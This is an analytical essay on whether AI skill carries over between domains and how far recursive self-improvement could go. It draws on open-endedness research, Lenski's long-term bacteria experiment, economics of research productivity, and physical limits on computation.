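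The opposing view is that general skill carries over from one domain to another. The best evidence comes from early language models. Epoch AI recalls that models trained only to predict ordinary web text overtook specialised programs at many language tasks. One of Reed's readers adds that the ability to generalise may appear suddenly. A neural network that has only memorised its examples can, after much more training, start to handle new ones correctly, an effect called "grokking". The same reader expects companies to use AI first in industries where it is easy to adopt, which would give AI systems some of the practice they lack.

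Reed's point about missing data partly assumes what he needs to prove. The two sides disagree about whether experience of planning, arguing and spotting mistakes in other domains is relevant to negotiating a contract, and whether any relevant examples exist depends on the answer. His point about simulation is stronger for some domains than for others. Astronauts could practise landing on the moon in simulators before anyone had done it because engineers knew the physics. Nobody understands customer taste that well, so a new restaurant has to open before its owner can find out whether people like the food.

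Existing benchmarks can't show which view is right, because we rarely know what a model practised during training. The rapid rise on ARC-AGI-3 might reflect general skill or practice on similar games. Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, which no model has trained for, and checking whether it correlates with general capability. A controlled experiment would be more convincing. A developer could take two copies of a model, give one a lot of extra training in only coding and maths, and then test both on tasks judged by real-world results, such as running a small shop or getting a chemical reaction to work. If the extra training helped substantially with these tasks, skill carries over, but if it helped only with coding and maths, Reed is right about how these systems learn. A developer's accounts would also be informative, because each new domain should take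 less additional data and specialist work than the last if skill carries over, but not if Reed is right.

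## What it takes to find and master the next domain

People currently choose most of the domains that AI systems learn, so those domains are already known. A mind that kept improving far beyond the human level would have to find new domains for itself. Mastering them would take time, energy and experiments, and a domain could turn out not to be worth those resources.

### Search without a final goal

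Open-ended search keeps generating new tasks and solutions without a fixed final goal. Evolution is the usual example, since it has produced new kinds of organism for more than three billion years without aiming at any of them. A satnav's search, by contrast, ends when it finds the fastest route to one address.

Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, argue that AI systems need something similar to become steadily more general. A fixed collection of text goes out of date, and a simulator contains only the kinds of task its designers built in. A driving simulator might offer a million combinations of weather and traffic, but a system can't learn to change a tyre in it if the designers didn't include a jack. Jiang and colleagues propose an outer loop that searches for new training material and an inner loop that learns from it.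 The outer loop should favour tasks at the edge of what the system can already do, much like the problems Yudkowsky placed between the trivial and the impossible.

Jiang and colleagues call one system more general than another only if it can do everything the other can and something more, which is also how the comparison of AI models avoided weights. This definition doesn't support their claim that a system which keeps becoming more general will eventually overtake any system that doesn't. A program could learn new card games forever and never learn to cook, so by their definition it would never overtake a competent cook. The kind of domain the outer loop searches for therefore matters as much as whether the loop keeps running.

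Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define an open-ended system by how well an observer can predict what it produces. Let error(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting item number T after seeing the first t items. The output is novel if, for every t and every later T, there is some T′ after T with

error(t, T′) > error(t, T)

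so that someone who stopped watching would always find something still harder to predict further on. The output is learnable if

error(t′, T) < error(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T

so that watching for longer always helps. A system is open-ended for an observer if its output is both.

The two conditions rule out noise. A television showing random static is learnable at first, but once the viewer knows that every dot is equally likely to be black or white, later static is no harder to predict than earlier static. If somebody keeps switching the television to unrelated channels, the viewer sees new things, but earlier channels don't help to predict later ones. Whether a system meets the conditions also depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse can't learn anything from the designs, an engineering student can learn from each one, and an alien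 who knows far more about flight finds nothing new in them.

This definition covers whether novelty continues but not how much the observer gains from it. For example, a machine might print 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, 15/16 and so on, while an observer always expects every later number to equal the last one she saw. After seeing 1/2, she will be wrong by 1/4 about the next number, by 3/8 about the one after, and by more about each later one, so the output is novel. Each number she sees makes her less wrong about the rest, so it is also learnable. The machine is therefore open-ended for her, even though her error about the next number halves at each step and the numbers never reach 1. A cleverer observer would quickly spot the rule and find nothing new in the later numbers.

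Under this definition, the observer also decides which errors count, and therefore what is worth learning. A machine that endlessly designed new postage stamps might be open-ended for a collector and useless to everyone else. Hughes and colleagues say a central difficulty of the field has been getting a search to regularly produce things that are both new and interesting to people. They hope language models can help, because models trained on human writing have learned a good deal about what people find interesting.

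### Systems that ran out of surprises

In 1990 the biologist Thomas Ray put a self-copying program, 80 instructions long, into a simulated computer called Tierra, where its descendants competed for memory and processing time. Copying errors soon produced parasites, about half as long, that used their neighbours' instructions to copy themselves. Hosts that could resist the parasites evolved next, but the runs eventually settled into variations on what had already appeared. In 1998 Mark Bedau and colleagues compared several artificial worlds with the fossil record and found that new adaptations kept accumulating in the fossils but not in any of the artificial worlds.

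Later systems created tasks as well as solutions. POET, which Rui Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, generated obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers while training the walkers to cross them. In the original version, the number of new courses it produced and solved levelled off. A year later the researchers gave it a richer way of describing terrain, and the number kept rising throughout a much longer run.

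AdA, a DeepMind agent from 2023, learned in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible task variants, and its training favoured the variants from which it could learn most. According to Hughes and colleagues, its new abilities began to level off after about a month of training. They attribute this to both the limited variety of the tasks and the size of the agent's neural network, so a richer world alone might not have kept it improving. They also count AlphaGo as open-ended for human observers, since it kept finding ways to beat people who had studied its earlier play. But Go has a finite number of positions, so this can't continue forever, and playing Go doesn't lead a system to other domains such as chemistry.

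These plateaus show that artificial worlds run out of novelty, which is not very surprising, since somebody had to write them. They are weak evidence about the real world, because its chemistry doesn't depend on what a designer wrote.

More recent systems search among computer programs instead, using language models to suggest changes. In 2025 Google DeepMind tried its system AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. The system matched the best known answer in about three quarters and improved on it in about a fifth. The same year, Jenny Zhang and colleagues let a coding program called the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrite itself for 80 rounds, which raised its score on one benchmark from 20% to 50%. Eighty rounds are too few to show whether the score would have levelled off. In both cases people chose the problems and the scoring, so neither system was finding new domains.

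*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) places many current systems, such as language models with added memory, between static programs and fully open-ended ones. Some signs of a plateau have already appeared. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that many people have informally noticed that AI systems working alone on improving algorithms soon hit diminishing returns.

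### Sixty thousand generations of bacteria

The best-measured case of long-running improvement is an experiment that the biologist Richard Lenski began in 1988 with twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli*, all started from the same ancestor. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population into a fresh flask containing a little glucose, and the bacteria grow back a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations, the researchers freeze a sample, which they can later revive to compete with its own descendants. Fitness is the descendants' growth rate divided by the ancestor's in such a contest, so a fitness of 1.5 means that the descendants grow 50% faster.

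Biologists usually expect a population in an unchanging environment to run out of improvements. Lenski's group fitted two curves to the first 50,000 generations. One has a ceiling:

fitness = 1 + 0.7007 t / (t + 4431)

where t is the number of generations. It can never exceed 1.7007. The other is a power law with no ceiling:

fitness = (0.00515 t + 1)^0.095

In *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015) ran more than 1,100 further contests with nine of the populations to see which curve better predicted the next 10,000 generations. Fitness rose 5.1% between generations 40,000 and 60,000, compared with the 3.9% predicted by the power law and the 1.3% predicted by the curve with a ceiling.

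The lack of a ceiling makes only a limited practical difference because further gains take so long. According to the power law, fitness rose by about 46% in the first 10,000 generations, but doubling it from its level at generation 60,000 would take nearly 90 million more generations, or about 37,000 years at 6.6 generations a day.

Two later papers bear on how far to trust the curve. *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms* points out that the gains slow sharply between about 15,000 and 20,000 generations, when the pattern of useful mutations also changes. If evolution went through two distinct phases, one smooth curve may not describe both well. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, show that the choice of scale can create an apparent trend. In a simulated example, fitness per generation keeps rising after fitness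 per daily cycle has stopped rising. They reanalysed Lenski's data and found the same long-term trend on both scales, although which population was fittest depended on the scale.

The experiment supports the argument about domains only by analogy. Bacteria don't reason about which mutation to try, and fitness in a flask of sugar water is not intelligence. We also can't infer from sixty thousand generations what happens after sixty million, and no cell can divide infinitely fast. But the experiment shows that even a domain as simple as eating glucose can leave a great deal of room for improvement, and that a curve with a ceiling can fit the early data well and still put the ceiling too low.

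The closest thing to a new domain in the experiment was citrate, which was always in the flasks but which the ancestor couldn't eat in those conditions. After about 31,000 generations, one population evolved the ability to eat it, and none of the other eleven had done so by generation 60,000. The researchers had to leave the citrate-eating population off the fitness curve because their standard contests no longer worked for it. Another population improved the least of the nine and also had the lowest fitness, although one might expect the least fit bacteria to have the most room to improve. Lenski and colleagues suspect that its early mutations led it into a dead end. Whether a population found the next opportunity seems to have depended on chance and its history, even though every flask contained citrate.

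### Why progress gets more expensive

People can search more intelligently than bacteria, but they need more and more researchers to keep progressing at the same rate. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate that a given number of researchers can achieve. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The chip industry roughly kept to this pace from 1971 to 2014, but in 2014 it needed 18 times as many researchers as in 1971. Its research productivity therefore fell by about 7% a year, or by half every ten years. Bloom and colleagues also found declines in farming and medicine, and in the American economy as a whole, research productivity halved about every 13 years.

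This result depends on counting each doubling as the same amount of progress. Over those 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip grew about three million times. If we count the transistors added each year instead of the percentage growth, each researcher was achieving about 160,000 times as much at the end as at the start. Both measures are valid. Percentage growth is the natural one for an economist who wants to know whether growth can continue, and Bloom and colleagues show that a constant number of researchers wouldn't have sustained that growth. The industry could afford 18 times as many researchers because people kept finding new uses for faster chips.

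New discoveries take increasing effort, partly because researchers have more to learn before they can start. The economist Benjamin Jones calls this the burden of knowledge. He found that people who went on to make great discoveries and inventions started doing research at about 23 in 1900 and at about 31 in 2000. If a career ends at 60, the later start shortens it from 37 years to 29. Researchers have also specialised more and worked in larger teams, so nobody has to learn everything. This helps, but someone who knows only one field is less likely to notice that a method from another field would solve her problem.

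### Combining old ideas

Charles Jones, another economist, found a reason rising difficulty needn't end exponential growth. In a 2023 paper, he treats new ideas as recipes made from existing ingredients. N ingredients allow 2^N possible recipes, since each ingredient is either in or out. Suppose most recipes are bad and very good ones are exponentially rare, with half of all recipes reaching level 1, a quarter reaching level 2, an eighth reaching level 3, and so on. To have a reasonable chance of finding a recipe at level q, someone has to try about 2^q of them.

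| Ingredients | Possible recipes | Best level, if people try them all | Best level, if they try 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | about 10 | about 10 |
| 20 | about a million | about 20 | about 10 |
| 40 | about a trillion | about 40 | about 10 |
| 80 | about 10^24 | about 80 | about 10 |

In the third column, the quality of the best recipe doubles whenever the number of ingredients doubles. If the number of ingredients grows exponentially, so does the quality of the best recipe, even though the chance that any one recipe is that good becomes extremely small. As in the 2^n example, each added ingredient doubles the number of possible recipes, but here only the best one counts.

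The last column shows that new ingredients don't help at all in this example if people can try only 1,000 recipes. With 80 ingredients, a machine that tested a billion recipes a second would need about 38 million years to test them all. Jones's result therefore requires somebody to find the good combinations without testing each one, and the ability to tell in advance which are promising is a large part of what we mean by intelligence. The result also requires the number of ingredients to keep growing exponentially, which in his model takes an exponentially growing number of researchers. The number of people can't grow like that for much longer, but the number of AI systems might for a while.

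### Costs that machines would and wouldn't escape

AI would remove most of the burden of knowledge. Each human researcher has to spend decades learning what the previous generation knew, but a developer who has trained one model can copy it in minutes. An extra researcher would then cost only as much as running another copy. A single model can also know something about every field, so it might notice connections that specialists miss.

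Experiments would remain slow even if thinking became much faster. Suppose developing a drug takes four years of thinking and six years of tests on cells, animals and patients. If machines did the thinking a thousand times as fast, the project would still take six years and a day and a half. This example somewhat overstates the delay, because a better reasoner might design shorter trials or avoid drugs that were going to fail. But some waits can't be shortened this way. Richard Lenski's bacteria took about 25 years to reach 60,000 generations, and a machine that thought a million times as fast as he did would have had to wait just as long for them.

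Research on AI has its own slow and expensive experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, with the rest going into experiments. They also give a formula for what happens when AI speeds up only part of the work. If two necessary processes have efficiencies A₁ and A₂ and their computing costs add, the overall efficiency A is given by

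1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If A₁ and A₂ both start at 2, A is 1. Raising A₂ to 200 while A₁ stays the same raises A only to about 1.98, and no further improvement in A₂ can raise it to 2. Some components also have little room to improve. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

Money also limits how long spending can keep growing. If a company that spends $10 billion a year tripled its spending annually, its budget would exceed the size of the world economy in about nine years. Developers who want to progress faster than their budgets allow will need research to become cheaper.

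### Whether improvement pays for more improvement

The obvious way to make AI research cheaper is to have AI do it, but the gains from self-improvement can still shrink until they stop. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) gives the example of a program that makes other programs faster. Applied to itself, it might become 20% faster the first time, 3% the second, and soon no faster at all.

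How quickly AI improves depends on how much past progress helps developers make further progress. Let A be the efficiency of AI algorithms, so that doubling A halves the computing power needed to build an equally capable system. Suppose that A starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to A^ε, where ε measures how much past progress helps. If ε is 0, past progress doesn't help, and A reaches 11 after ten units of time. If ε is 0.5, it reaches 36. If ε is 1, growth is exponential and A reaches about 22,000. If ε is 2, A would become infinite after just one unit of time, which Cunningham and colleagues would call an intelligence explosion. They call growth a self-sustaining acceleration whenever ε is above 1, because A then grows by a larger percentage each year even if nobody adds more people or chips. Below 1, the percentage growth falls but A can still increase forever, so the lack of an acceleration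 isn't evidence of a ceiling.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether AI research has crossed this threshold. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

They put the first at about 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. They put the third at about 6.5, because a model scores about 6.5 points higher on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index when trained with about 2.7 times the computing power, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect. The condition then holds if each additional point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%.

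The real figure seems to be lower. Engineers at Anthropic estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. Models had gained about 16 points since February 2025, when the company launched its coding agent and the benefit was not clearly above zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated the benefit, which would make the true figure lower still.

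But an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the return would have been about 6% per point at first and about 17% recently, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues say there is ample evidence that the return has been rising.

The threshold is also very uncertain. One estimate they list has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still only tripled, each point would need to raise productivity by just 7%, and the 9% figure would be enough. Another estimate, for small models, is 1.5 times a year, which would raise the threshold to about 42%. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold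 in six months. That would lower the return to research and raise the threshold. In a research note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, by contrast, predicts that AI models will become central to AI research, but that friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential, because adding computing power and agents will bring more repetition and waste. However, the 15% threshold leaves out the money that better AI earns, which developers can spend on more chips and data. That feedback loop is slower, but it makes an acceleration easier to achieve.

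The kind of capability that accelerates matters to the argument from uneven domains. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. The loop needs only the narrow ones. AI systems might keep getting better at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers quickly, while improving slowly at running a hospital. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than an acceleration in everything, although a narrow system might discover a method of learning that works much more widely.

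A mathematical result limits what any loop can achieve without outside information. Yampolskiy describes a proof by Matt Mahoney about a program that writes an improved program, which writes another, and so on, with no other input. We can describe the nth program by giving the first program and the number n, which takes only about log₂ n extra bits, so a million rewrites add about 20 bits of complexity. The program can become much faster this way, but by Legg's theorem it can't become a much more general predictor without taking in information. In most domains, somebody has to run experiments to get that information.

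### What physics allows

Even if every cost fell as far as it could, computation takes energy and matter. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least

k T ln 2

of energy as heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. A device that runs on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain, can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. Landauer's limit applies only to erasing, and a computer could in principle avoid it by working in such a way that every step can be undone. A colder computer could also erase more bits with the same energy.

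In 2000, Seth Lloyd, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked out limits that apply to any computer, whatever its design. Quantum mechanics allows a system with energy E to take at most 4E/h steps a second, where h is Planck's constant. Lloyd calculated that a computer that converted one kilogram of matter entirely into energy, by E = mc², could take about 5 × 10^50 steps a second and store about 10^31 bits. It would be impractical because it would run at around a billion degrees. In 2002, he estimated that the whole observable universe could have performed at most about 10^120 steps since the Big Bang, using about 10^90 bits.

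These limits restrict some problems much more than others. The table shows the longest input a computer could handle with a method that takes 2^n steps for an input of length n, and with one that takes n² steps.

| Computer | Longest input with 2^n steps | Longest input with n² steps |
|---|---|---|
| A billion steps a second, for a year | 54 | about 180 million |
| Lloyd's one-kilogram computer, for a year | 193 | about 10^29 |
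| The observable universe, since the Big Bang | 398 | about 10^60 |

With the slow method, going from an ordinary computer to the entire universe makes the longest input only about seven times as long.

Future computation is also limited, if current ideas about the universe are right. The universe's expansion is accelerating, which will eventually carry most other galaxies out of reach. Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman calculated in 2004 that, if the acceleration continues, no civilisation could ever process more than about 10^120 further bits.

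Yampolskiy concludes that the available matter limits how intelligent any real system can be. We can make the argument more exact. A mind with B bits of memory can be in only 2^B states, so there are finitely many minds of that size, counting two minds as the same if they respond identically to everything. At least one of them must score highest on any fixed measure of success. The space of problems is unbounded, because mathematicians can always define longer ones. Strings of 400 binary digits already outnumber the steps in Lloyd's estimate for the universe.

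The limit may be very far away. A current AI chip weighs a kilogram or two with its casing and does roughly 10^15 to 10^16 arithmetic operations a second. If its successors doubled in speed every two years, they would take more than two centuries to reach Lloyd's limit. Solid circuits would melt long before then, so engineers would have to abandon them.
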